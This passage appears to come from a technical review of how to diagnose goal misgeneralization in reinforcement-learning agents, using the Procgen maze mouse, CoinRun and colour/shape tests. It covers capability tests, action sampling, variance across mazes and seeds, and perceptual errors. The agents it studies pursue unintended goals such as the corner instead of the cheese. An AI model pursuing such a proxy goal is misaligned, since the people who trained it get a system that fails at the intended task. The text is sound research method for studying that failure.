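Fine-tuning can show that an agent has a skill its behaviour does not display. To apply Shah and colleagues' proposed definition of capability to the mouse, an experimenter would fine-tune the existing agent on mazes with distant cheese, train a new network on the same mazes, and compare how many training steps each needs to become reliable. If the existing agent needs 1 per cent as many steps as the new network, it probably had most of the necessary skill already.

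Shah and colleagues require that the agent in each of their examples visibly retain some capabilities in the test setting, which is easier to check but less specific. For the agent that followed a misleading bot around the spheres, the capabilities they list are traversing the environment and imitating another agent. To achieve the intended goal, the agent would have had to stop imitating the bot and discover the correct order by exploring. Neither listed capability shows that it could do this, so a tuning experiment would add evidence even in this fairly clear case.

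Tuning, like more varied training, is likely to change the agent's goal as well, because each tuning maze rewards reaching the cheese, not the corner. The test of capability is still valid, since it is meant to measure how readily the agent can use its existing skill to reach the cheese. But the tuned agent's choices are weak evidence of what the original agent was pursuing.

The amount of training needed to change a goal varies. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly. In Cheese in the Corner, the standard method failed to correct agents when 1 per cent of levels distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, even though agents spent roughly two million of their 200 million training steps in such levels. In both cases, these levels were mixed into training from the start. Tuning only on distinguishing levels could work much faster,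 because the agent would no longer earn rewards for going to the corner.

An experimenter can make tuning more informative by leaving out the kind of route used in the test. For example, the tuning mazes could have cheese only a few squares beyond the decision square, in directions away from the corner, and the test mazes could have it thirty squares away. If the mouse then fetches the distant cheese, it must already have known how to follow long routes, or have needed very little practice to extend what it knew. If it improves only on short routes, its difficulty with long ones is more likely a navigation problem.

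### False beliefs about what is reachable

An agent that plans can walk directly to the wrong goal because of a navigational fault. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies agents that generate possible future situations, choose one as a target and act to bring it about. If such an agent misjudges which targets it can reach, it may pursue an impossible one, or dismiss a reachable one and turn to a riskier alternative. One source of these errors is training on short runs, which cover little of the environment and so give the agent no experience of distant targets.

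A mouse that planned in this way might value the cheese more than the corner but judge distant cheese to be out of reach. It would then go directly to the corner, without the loops or detours that usually reveal a lost agent. Zhao argues that correcting false beliefs about reachability reduces both capability failures and goal misgeneralization. Judging a target requires knowing whether and how the agent could reach it, which is part of the agent's capability. An agent that judges targets correctly is also less likely to favour a bad one.

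This argument about how the categories relate has not been tested experimentally. Zhao's experiments measure errors in judging reachability, how often agents pursue impossible targets, and performance in unfamiliar tasks, but they don't sort the agents' failures into the two classes. Still, the argument helps explain why tuning can leave the diagnosis unsettled. If a few examples teach the planning mouse that distant cheese is reachable, it counts as capable under the definition of Shah and colleagues, and its earlier walks to the corner count as goal misgeneralization. Yet the mouse always valued the cheese more, and only its estimate of what it could reach had to change.

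## Random choice of actions

A mouse may pursue only the cheese, know how to reach it, and still end up elsewhere because its policy draws each move at random. A small chance of a wrong move at every fork adds up over a long route, so the mouse misses distant cheese more often than nearby cheese, just as it would if reaching the corner were a competing goal.

### From scores to moves

The network's last layer gives each action *a* a score *z*<sub>*a*</sub>, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

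π(*a*) = exp(*z*<sub>*a*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*b*</sub>/*T*).

The program then draws an action from those probabilities. The temperature *T* is normally 1. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely action, and a higher one makes the probabilities more equal. If two moves have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at *T* = 1, those probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16 at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely action approaches 1.

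Training deliberately preserves some of this randomness. The entropy of a policy at a given moment, −Σ π(*a*) ln π(*a*), is zero if one action is certain and highest if all actions are equally likely. Langosco and colleagues added 0.01 times the entropy to the quantity that training maximizes, so that the agent would keep trying alternatives. For a choice between two moves, the entropy is 0.69 at even odds and 0.20 at 95 to 5, so the bonus is only about 0.005 larger at even odds. The bonus matters most where the choice of move hardly affects the reward, which is common in mazes. With their discount of 0.999 per step, a wrong step followed by a step back reduces the discounted value of the cheese by about 0.2 per cent, so training puts little pressure on the network to eliminate mistakes it can undo.

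Entropy can make an agent look more random than it is. The network has 15 outputs because Procgen uses the same set for every game, but the mouse has only five actions. Three outputs move it left, three right, one up and one down, and seven leave it where it is. A network that is certain to move right but splits the probability evenly over the three outputs for that move has an entropy of 1.10, against a maximum of 2.71. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure*, found that 32 to 66 per cent of the entropy in eight Procgen games was among actions with identical effects. An experimenter should therefore add up the probabilities of the outputs for each action before judging how undecided the mouse is.

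Runs in a record can vary for three reasons. The agent chooses its actions at random. Levels also differ, so an agent may be more likely to succeed in one than in another. If the record covers several training runs, the agents differ too, because the same training procedure produces a different network when the random seed changes.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the mouse has a 5 per cent chance at each fork of taking a wrong turn from which it never recovers. Its chance of passing *k* forks is 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 90 per cent for 2 forks and 54 per cent for 12. Its goal is the same in both mazes, but a plot of its successes against distance would look like that of a mouse that gives up distant cheese for the corner.

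The first move from the decision square is a single draw, so compounding cannot explain one result from Grietzer and Turner's hand-edited mazes. When they lengthened the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, a first move towards the cheese reliably became less likely.

The formula 0.95<sup>*k*</sup> breaks down if the mouse can recover. Let *w* be the chance of taking the wrong branch at a fork and *r* the chance of coming back to the fork afterwards. The mouse eventually gets past the fork with probability

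(1 − *w*) / (1 − *wr*).

If *w*, the chance of a wrong turn at each fork, is 0.05 and the mouse comes back from nine wrong turns in ten, it passes 12 forks 94 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent if it never comes back. With that rate of recovery, it would have to take the wrong branch about 34 per cent of the time to lose 5 per cent of its runs at every fork. A run in a Procgen maze can last 500 steps, according to *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), so a mouse that is 30 steps from the cheese has time for many detours.

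Compounding is therefore a strong explanation only if wrong turns are frequent or hard to undo. In CoinRun, some mistakes can't be undone because they kill the character. In the maze, a wrong turn may take the mouse to the top-right corner, where its training gives it little reason to leave. If the mouse enters that branch by chance and stays there, its behavior from the fork onwards looks like that of a mouse seeking the corner.

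Forks that lie on the way to both goals can be used to test whether carelessness explains a mouse's choices. A mouse that is merely careless should take wrong turns about as often at these shared forks as at similar decision squares, where the routes to the two goals diverge. If it goes wrong 5 per cent of the time at shared forks but takes the corner branch 40 per cent of the time at decision squares, something other than carelessness must account for most of the difference.

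### Variation within and between levels

Let *p* be the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese in a particular maze, and score each run 1 if it does and 0 if not. For a single run in a randomly chosen maze, the variance of the score is

total variance = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*),

where E is the average over mazes. The term E[*p*(1 − *p*)] measures the variation that random draws produce within a maze, and Var(*p*) measures how much the mouse's chances differ between mazes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same identity to language models that answer benchmark questions.

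A mouse with *p* = 0.7 in every maze has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 within mazes and zero between them. An all-or-nothing mouse, which always gets the cheese in 70 per cent of mazes and never gets it in the rest, has a variance of zero within mazes and 0.21 between them. The total is the same for both because the total variance of a yes/no score depends only on its average, so single runs cannot tell these mice apart.

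The same limitation applies to the statistics of Mini and colleagues, which come from one run in each of 5,239 mazes. Their regression on maze features shows that the mouse's chances differ between mazes. But a wrong prediction for a run could come from an unlucky draw or from a maze feature that the regression left out.

Running each maze just twice would help tell the two mice apart. The mouse with *p* = 0.7 everywhere will end differently in 42 per cent of the pairs on average, while the all-or-nothing mouse will always end the same way. With only ten mazes, the chance that the random mouse shows no disagreement is about 0.4 per cent. Both runs of a maze must start identically but use different random numbers for the actions, since the same random numbers would reproduce the same run.

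To measure how much variation comes from each source, the experimenter can run each maze *k* times and record the share of successes, *p̂*. These shares vary between mazes even if *p* does not. With ten runs per maze, the shares of the mouse with *p* = 0.7 everywhere have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The experimenter has to subtract this sampling noise:

variance within mazes: *W* = *k*/(*k* − 1) × the average of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)

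variance between mazes: *B* = Var(*p̂*) − *W*/*k*.

Suppose the mouse runs ten times in each of many mazes and succeeds in 70 per cent of all runs, and the variance of the observed shares is 0.10. The average of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is then 0.11, so *W* is 0.122 and *B* is 0.088. About 42 per cent of the total variance lies between mazes. Without the correction, the figure would be 48 per cent. With two runs per maze the correction is much larger, and with one run the formula for *W* divides by zero.

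Repeated runs in the same mazes do not replace runs in more mazes. Ten runs in each of 50 mazes are not 500 independent observations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this point about repeated answers to the same question. Treating the runs as independent usually makes the average look more precise than it is.

A large variance between mazes doesn't show that the mouse has competing goals, because a mouse that can't navigate certain layouts or detect cheese in certain places also fails in the same mazes every time. Compounding errors also increase the variance between mazes. If half the mazes have 2 forks and half have 12, the careless mouse that doesn't recover from its errors has a variance of 0.168 within mazes and 0.033 between them, although it has one goal and the same error rate at every fork.

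A large variance within mazes also does not rule out competing goals, because two goals could influence the mouse almost equally, so that the random choice of action decides the outcome. Repeated runs measure how much chance contributes to the results, but the experimenter has to examine the fork itself to find out whether chance is deciding between competing goals.

### Reading the probabilities directly

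An experimenter with access to the network can place the mouse on the decision square, feed in the image and read off the probability of each move without running the agent. Mini and colleagues found that sampling runs added a lot of noise, so they drew an arrow on every free square of the maze instead. The arrow's horizontal component is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical component is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down.

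The arrows give a quick overview, but the subtraction discards the information that matters when the choice at a fork is close. If the branches lead left and right and the mouse is equally likely to take either, the two probabilities cancel and the arrow has no horizontal part. A mouse that almost always stands still produces nearly the same arrow.

The probability of a single move can understate how often the mouse takes the cheese branch first. Suppose that at the decision square it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.45, towards the corner with probability 0.15 and back the way it came with probability 0.10, and otherwise stands still. After standing still, or going back and returning, the mouse faces the same probabilities again, because it has no memory. If it always returns, it enters the cheese branch first with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent.

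Mini and colleagues score whole routes with what they call the normalized path probability. They multiply the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to a square and take the *t*-th root of the product, where *t* is the number of moves. This removes the effect of compounding, so a short path and a long one get the same score if the mouse is equally reliable at every step of both. However, a mouse gets no credit for recovering from a wrong move, and harmless pauses lower its score. A mouse that stands still half the time on every square scores at most 0.5, even if it never takes a wrong turn.

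The experimenter can also calculate *p* for a maze without sampling. The maze is deterministic and the mouse has no memory, so *p* depends only on the policy's action probabilities on each square. A program can start with all the probability on the first square. At each of 500 steps, it spreads the remaining probability over the neighbouring squares according to the policy and sets aside whatever reaches the cheese. The total set aside is *p*. With exact values of *p* for every maze, the variance split needs no correction for the number of runs.

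### Always taking the likeliest move

Another control is to stop drawing the mouse's moves at random and have it always take the most likely one, so that each maze always ends the same way. If a mouse that sometimes went to the corner now always gets the cheese, its earlier misses probably came from the random draws. If it still goes to the corner in some mazes, unlucky draws are not the main reason it goes there.

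This control, which always takes the most likely action, tests a different policy, and that policy can fail in ways the original did not. A mouse without memory that starts stepping back and forth between two squares will never stop, because only a less likely move could free it. If the most likely action on a square is to stand still, the image never changes and the mouse never leaves.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show this kind of trap in a simpler task in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for every wrong guess. They trained an agent that always takes the action it values most. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess for the rest of the run. Two variants did no better in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at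 random after its first mistake, and the other didn't repeat labels it had already tried.

In Procgen, the rule for choosing actions can reverse the verdict on whether an agent is competent. Keshari trained six agents on each of eight games and tested the same networks with both rules on the same new levels. These are the average returns in four of the games, next to those of an agent that picks among the 15 outputs at random:

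| Game | Random agent | Moves drawn from the policy | Likeliest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, all six agents scored well above the random agent when they sampled their actions, but below it when they always took the most likely action. An experimenter who tested them only the second way would have concluded that they had learned nothing useful. Sampling had the opposite effect in FruitBot, so it does not always help.

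Keshari suggests that agents fall below random play when they repeat a failing path, but did not test this directly. Another possible cause is that the most likely output may not produce the most likely move. If three outputs that move the agent right have probability 0.2 each and the one that moves it up has 0.4, choosing the most likely output moves the agent up, although the total probability of moving right is 0.6. Adding the probabilities of equivalent outputs before choosing changed the kind of move on 38 per cent of steps in Miner and 73 per cent in Heist. The agents still scored below random play in both games, so the splitting of a move's probability across several outputs is not the main cause.

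These effects may differ in size for the maze agent. Keshari's agents trained for 8 million steps, while those of Langosco and colleagues trained for 200 million, and longer training may leave a policy with fewer states where the top actions are almost equally likely. Keshari's eight games also did not include the plain Maze game. But a single trap on the route is enough to ruin a run, so the risk remains for any agent without memory.

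An experimenter can reduce this problem by counting stuck runs separately and lowering the temperature from 1 in stages. As the temperature falls, runs should end at the corner less often if unlucky draws caused those endings, while a rise in stuck runs would suggest loops. The experimenter can also take the most likely move only at the decision square and sample moves everywhere else. This removes randomness from the choice between the branches but still lets the mouse escape from places where it might otherwise get stuck.

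*Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) tests learned planners with a stricter rule, under which they take the best action that leads to a state they have not yet visited. It avoids random choices because they blur the results, even though they help to prevent cycles. In a maze without loops, the stricter rule stops the mouse from going back and forth but also from backing out of a dead end, so the first wrong branch ends the run.

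Published Procgen results usually involve randomly drawn actions. Keshari checked the code of twelve earlier projects, eleven of which tested agents on new levels. For the kind of agent discussed here, all eleven drew actions at random from the agent's policy, and in nine of them the test code did not explicitly set a rule for choosing actions.

### An even chance at the fork

Suppose the experimenter reads the probabilities at a decision square and finds that the mouse is equally likely to take either branch. This is what one would expect if nothing in the maze influences the choice, and also if the cheese and the corner both influence it strongly and equally. The softmax hides the difference because it depends only on how far apart the scores are. For the two branches at *T* = 1,

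ln(*p*<sub>cheese</sub> / *p*<sub>corner</sub>) = *z*<sub>cheese</sub> − *z*<sub>corner</sub>,

with *p* here the probability of each first move. Raising both scores by the same amount leaves the odds between the branches at one to one.

The probabilities of the other actions give some evidence of whether the mouse favors both branches or has no preference among actions. If both branches have high scores, they should take nearly all the probability, perhaps 0.49 each. If all 15 outputs had equal scores, the mouse would stand still nearly half the time. But a general habit of moving forward through passages would also raise the scores of both branches, so two high probabilities do not establish that the mouse has two goals.

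Even odds could also reflect uncertainty about the route. In the guessing task, Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy without memory draws each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it is correct. An agent that draws the correct label with probability π needs 1/π guesses on average, so it does better by keeping some probability on unlikely labels. If two labels have an 80 and a 20 per cent chance of being correct, the best policy draws them with probabilities of two thirds and one third. A mouse that seeks only the cheese but cannot tell which branch leads to it could also do well by dividing its choices, if it can come back and try again.

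The best policy would behave this way, but a trained network may not. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the entropy bonus does not depend on what the agent is uncertain about, so it does not reliably produce the right amount of randomness in the right places. In the maze, almost all the decision squares the network encountered in training were inside the five-by-five region, so training did little to set the probabilities at forks elsewhere. Even odds at those forks may serve no purpose.

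Changing the maze is more informative than measuring the odds at one fork more precisely. If the mouse chooses at random, the odds should stay roughly even when the experimenter moves the cheese closer or removes it. If the mouse has two equally strong goals, moving the cheese closer should make it favour that branch, and removing the cheese should send it firmly towards the corner. Uncertainty about the route could produce the same changes, because the route to nearby cheese is easier to trace and a mouse without cheese may fall back on its usual direction. To separate these cases, the experimenter could close some side passages along the route to the cheese without shortening it. A mouse that was unsure of the way should become more decisive, but one divided between two goals has no obvious reason to.

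These comparisons work best in log-odds, the quantity on the left of the equation above. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. An influence of the same strength is therefore harder to see at a fork where the agent strongly favors one path than at one where the paths are about equally likely. Grietzer and Turner suspected that straight-line distance would have shown a clearer effect on the scores around the decision square than on how often the mouse got the cheese.

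### Pooling different training runs

Suppose an experimenter trains ten agents instead of one, each with a different random seed. In every maze with a decision square, the same seven always go to the cheese and the other three always go to the corner. No agent mixes its choices, but if the experimenter pools their runs, the agent goes to the cheese in 70 per cent of them, as if there were one undecided agent.

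Repeated runs do not reveal this error if they come from different agents. Every maze has a success rate of 70 per cent, so the formulas for *W* and *B* give a variance of 0.21 within mazes and zero between them. A mouse that chooses at random would produce the same variances, but no agent in the sample chose at random at the fork.

Keeping the agents' records separate and calculating the split for each agent solves this problem. In this example, every agent has zero variance within mazes and between mazes, and all 0.21 is between agents. Agents can also differ in which mazes they fail in. If each of the ten gets the cheese in 70 per cent of mazes, but in a different 70 per cent, their overall scores are the same and only a maze-by-maze comparison shows the difference. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) makes a similar separation in supervised learning, dividing the variance of a test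 score into noise from the finite test set and instability between trainings.

Pooling runs across agents also makes the experiment seem more informative about the training procedure than it is. If each of the ten agents completes 1,000 runs, treating all 10,000 as independent gives the 70 per cent figure a standard error of about half a percentage point. But the sample contains only ten agents, so the estimated share of agents that the procedure would turn into cheese-seekers has a standard error of about 15 points.

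The same problem can arise within a single training run if the experimenter combines results from different stages. In six of the codebases that Keshari examined, the test score is a running average over recent episodes, so it combines results from several successive versions of the network. If an agent switched from going to the corner to going to the cheese during that period, the average would make it look divided between them.

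There is no sign that pooling created the original maze results. Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several training seeds, and the mixed record that Mini and colleagues analysed comes from one finished network. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone could change which colours their agents preferred. Mini and colleagues also describe 15 maze networks, one for each size of the training region, so a difference between two of them could come from the region size or from the seed.

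## Misperceived objects and scenes

A mouse that seeks only the cheese, navigates well and always takes its most likely move will still miss the cheese if its network doesn't register it. The cheese may be missing from the image the network receives, or present in a form the network never learned to use. Either way, the mouse tends to miss the cheese in the same mazes every time, so repeated runs don't expose the error.

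### What reaches the network

Procgen draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. Each pixel has three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so the input is three grids, called colour channels, with 12,288 numbers in all. Yellow has no channel of its own, and a pure yellow pixel has 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue one. An object shows up in a channel only where its numbers differ from those around it, so a red line on a black background shows up only in the red channel.

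In the largest mazes, with 25 by 25 squares, each square is only two or three pixels wide after the image is shrunk, so a thin object can vanish. An object can also blend into a background of similar colour, or another object can cover it. An experimenter can check whether an object is missing from the input by comparing the input image with and without it. If the two images are identical, a network without memory cannot respond to the object, whatever the network's goal.

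If the images differ, the network may still fail to detect the object, and its action probabilities will then be the same as if the object were not there. A network that instead mistakes the cheese for a piece of wall will steer the mouse around it, so the mouse may reach the cheese less often than it would by accident. A network may also detect an object correctly only in the places where it appeared in training. This is easy to confuse with goal conflict, because either way the mouse does worse when the cheese is far from its training region.

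### Errors in a CoinRun network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for perceptual errors in a network they had trained on ordinary CoinRun levels for about two billion steps. The network chooses actions and also estimates its chance of finishing the level, with later success counting for slightly less. The researchers searched for moments when events turned out much better or worse than this estimate implied. They then used attribution, which divides a network's output among the parts of the image that contributed to it, to see which objects had affected the estimate.

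At one point the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network mistook the character itself, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the character did. More seriously, the network missed a buzzsaw when a moving enemy covered it while the character was in mid-air. By the time the buzzsaw reappeared, the character could no longer avoid it. The network has no memory, so it could not account for a buzzsaw it had detected a moment earlier.

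These are hand-picked cases from a network that failed on only about 1 level in 200, so they show that such errors occur but not how common they are. They also come from levels like the training levels, and errors that last one step there could last much longer if an experimenter puts an object where it never appeared in training.

The same study gives a reason to expect this. The character always appears in the centre of the CoinRun image, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so coins never appeared in the left half of the image. The researchers found an internal feature that responds strongly to coins, but also to a white square in the top left corner that indicates the character's speed. Nothing in training would have taught the network to treat a response on the left as a sign of a coin. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues watched jumping against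 the right-hand wall had the coin in view behind it, on the left, where a coin had probably never appeared in training. The agent may have had no interest in the coin, or it may not have recognized it there.

Hilton and colleagues also made the network partly blind to buzzsaws by editing its weights to remove the feature that detects them. The share of levels it failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, with no measurable change in its other failures. When they ran the original network on levels with invisible buzzsaws, it hit a buzzsaw in 32.20 per cent of them. The edit therefore produced about 39 per cent of the increase that complete blindness would, so the network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Detection can be partial, and a test with invisible objects gives a baseline for measuring how much of it remains.

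### Lines, gems and the shrinking image

In the clearest case of a perceptual explanation replacing an apparent preference, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looked like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the image often removed the objects. In a sample of 100 levels, the lines were invisible about 50 per cent of the time and the gems about 20 per cent. Objects that remained visible were one to four coloured pixels in size. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

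Unequal visibility can produce a preference by itself. Suppose that an agent goes to whichever object it can see, and picks either with equal probability if it sees both or neither. If the gem is visible in a share *v*<sub>gem</sub> of levels and the line in a share *v*<sub>line</sub>, the agent goes to the gem in a share

1/2 + (*v*<sub>gem</sub> − *v*<sub>line</sub>)/2

of levels, whether or not the two objects tend to vanish together. With visibilities of 0.8 and 0.5, that is 65 per cent, from an agent with no preference at all. The 89 per cent that Langosco and colleagues measured is well above this, so shrinking exaggerated the preference but probably did not create it.

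The same confound can make an agent with one consistent preference appear to have conflicting goals. For example, an agent may always take the line when it sees it, but sometimes fail to see the line, the gem or both, with the two failures independent. In 40 per cent of levels, it sees only the gem and takes it. In another 10 per cent, it sees neither and ends at the gem half the time. It therefore goes to the gem in 45 per cent of levels and to the line in 55 per cent, although it prefers the line whenever it sees both.

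Invisible goals during training may also have affected what the agents learned. If the line was missing from half the images, an agent could earn more reward by learning a search routine that doesn't depend on seeing the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest "follow the left wall" as an example. An agent with such a routine moves purposefully, but not towards anything it can see, and in a test the routine might lead it to either object.

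### Choosing by colour channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the test to make the objects equally visible. They redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours, with every colour channel at either 0 or 255, and used only five-by-five mazes with squares about 13 pixels wide. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents.

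The first agent trained on the yellow line reached the yellow gem before the red line in 81 per cent of runs, which amounts to a full preference after allowing for accidental contact. The effect remained after the researchers corrected for visibility. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of these agents strongly preferred the gem to the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. Two equally competent agents, numbered 3016 and 3472 after their seeds, made opposite choices. With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem, and some became less competent.

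If these agents were weighing colour against shape, it is hard to see why a green line should attract them more than a red one, since neither is yellow. The researchers' explanation is that each agent had come to rely on a particular colour channel:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | present | present | absent |
| Yellow gem | present | present | absent |
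| Red line | present | absent | absent |
| Green line | absent | present | absent |
| Blue line | absent | absent | present |

During training, the yellow line was equally bright in the red and green channels, so an agent could learn to find it through either. A green line looks the same as the training goal to an agent that uses only the green channel, so the agent chooses the line over the gem. A red line is absent from that channel, so the same agent goes to the gem, the only object it can detect. An observer would conclude that the agent cares about shape after running only the green test, or about colour after running only the red test.

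Most agents sought the gem in the red test, which would then mean that most had learned to use the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the backgrounds were the cause. The colours of Procgen's nine maze textures are spread unevenly over the channels, so the line may have been easier to pick out in one channel than another. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the difference between the red and green tests largely disappeared.

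They also offered these new agents a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. Agents that preferred the red line were somewhat less competent in this test than those that preferred the green one, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or the mouse.

If the channel explains the original result, an agent's choice between the green and red lines should predict its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. A linear regression across the 100 agents gave an *R*² of 0.56, so the first preference accounts for 56 per cent of the variation in the second, less than the researchers had expected. Sampling error can't account for most of the rest, because each preference comes from 1,000 levels and has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, while the agents' preferences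 ranged widely. The channel therefore explains much of the result but not all.

Agent-8894 is an exception. It preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel could not have detected the red line and would have taken the gem. The researchers suggest that this agent had learned to recognize the line's shape and also had a weaker preference for green.

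Another experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that colour channels alone explain the agents' choices. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a *red* line against black, so the goal appeared only in the red channel. They then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line looks identical to the training goal in the red channel, so the agents should have gone to it if channels alone explained their choices. Only about half did, and the others went to the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

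The yellow line's brightness in the green channel may have made agents less likely to choose it. When the same agents chose between a red line and a green or blue one, some reached the red line first in more than 80 per cent of runs, more often than if they had merely ignored the other line. They seem to have steered around the green or blue line, and the researchers suggest that they may have mistaken such lines for walls. If so, a yellow line could look partly like the goal and partly like a wall. Nobody has tested whether this explains why some agents chose the red gem.

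*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Brown and Young, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained agents to reach coloured crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings in mazes of eight by eight squares. Each square was 16 by 16 pixels, so no object could vanish through shrinking. When tested on new pairs of objects, agents tended to follow the shape of their training goal, especially if it was a cross. Black influenced them less than any other colour, possibly because the walls were also black. Each training procedure had only one seed, though the many combinations of colours and shapes partly compensate for that. The two studies together make it unlikely that maze agents generally prefer colour or shape, and the way the game draws its objects seems to matter a great deal.

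### Rare outcomes of training

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, to see how much identically trained agents can differ. White is bright in all three color channels, so there are more ways to detect it. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched the results for outliers.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was also highly competent. If such agents arise about once in 500 trainings, a researcher who trains ten agents has about a 2 per cent chance of getting one. Agents 56 and 3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were red, green or blue but was strongly drawn to purple lines, so it may have needed brightness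 in two channels to recognize a line.

Agent-9510 lost much of its competence when a level contained two white lines. Each line was identical to its training goal, but the agent had only encountered one at a time in training. Its trouble came from the unfamiliar number of goals in the scene, rather than from an unfamiliar object or a conflict between different kinds of goal. An observer might still describe an agent that dithers between two familiar objects as having conflicting goals. Any test that offers a choice between two objects carries this risk of misinterpretation if the agent trained with only one.

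Relying on a single color channel can also be enough to give an agent a mixed record. Against textured backgrounds, the same object may stand out in the green channel in one level and almost disappear in the next. The agent would then reach the object only in the first level, even though its goal and its way of detecting the object did not change.

### Testing what the agent can see

Presenting the object alone tests perception as well as navigation. If the mouse fetches distant cheese with no rival object present, it must have detected the cheese, unless it could have found it by searching. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested some of their agents with a black line and a black gem on a black background, so that neither object was visible. A few agents still reached one of the objects in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent. Success with a visible object is therefore evidence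 of detection only if it exceeds success with an invisible one in the same place.

Failure with the object alone is harder to interpret, because the mouse may have detected the cheese but been unable to reach it. The experimenter can make the route trivial by starting the mouse one or two squares from the cheese, while keeping the cheese at the same point in the image. If the mouse then walks away, it either has not registered the cheese or is pursuing something else more strongly. If it takes the cheese from two squares away but not from twenty, failure to detect cheese in that part of the image is no longer a good explanation.

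Removing the object gives a more sensitive test, because the experimenter can compare the action probabilities on the same square with and without it. Any difference shows that the object affects the policy there. If cheese at the end of a long passage raises the probability of the cheese branch from 0.20 to 0.35, the network detects the cheese even though the mouse usually goes to the corner. If the probabilities do not change at all, behaviour on that square cannot show whether the network failed to detect the cheese or detected it but did not use it.

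Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with their CoinRun agent. They fed the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimate, but being near the end of the level raised it considerably. This result fits both an agent that fails to recognize coins and one that recognizes them but attaches no value to them. It is also indirect evidence about behaviour, because the agent's actions come from a separate output of the network, the policy.

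Changing an object's colour can reveal which information the agent uses, as it did with the green and red lines. This works best if the experimenter changes one colour channel at a time and keeps the shape fixed. With the maze mouse, the experimenter could also keep the cheese unchanged and show the same maze against each of the nine backgrounds, so that the walls, the distances and the rival goal stay the same. If the mouse fetches the cheese against a dark background but goes to the corner against a yellowish one, perception is affecting the outcome. Goal conflict could still play a part, because cheese that the mouse detects only weakly may also attract it less.

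Enlarging the cheese has the same difficulty to a greater degree. Larger cheese is easier to detect, but it may also attract the mouse more, because more pixels resemble the goal. A mouse that switches from the corner to the enlarged cheese may have overlooked the small cheese, or it may have detected the small cheese but not been attracted to it strongly enough.

Increasing the cheese's size in stages, both with and without a rival object, can help to separate better detection from stronger attraction. Suppose that when the cheese is alone, the mouse finds it in 60 per cent of levels at normal size and 98 per cent at double size, and that a further increase makes no difference. Double size is then enough for detection. If the experimenter adds the rival and the mouse chooses the cheese more often at triple size than at double size, the larger cheese probably attracts it more strongly, since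 better detection is unlikely to be the reason. Very large cheese may look unfamiliar or cover neighbouring squares, so a decline at the largest sizes would not be surprising.

When both candidates are objects, the experimenter should make them equally visible before comparing them, with the same number of pixels after shrinking and the same contrast with the background in each channel. An agent's preference may then disappear, as an indifferent agent's apparent 65 per cent preference for the gem would. If it persists, the objects' visibility in the image did not cause it, but the network may still detect one object better than the other, as the agents that used a single channel did.

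A corner doesn't allow this comparison, because it is always in the same part of the image and the mouse doesn't have to recognise it. Poor visibility mostly affects the mouse's ability to find the cheese. As visibility declines, a mouse with mixed behaviour should go to the corner more often, whatever the balance between its goals.

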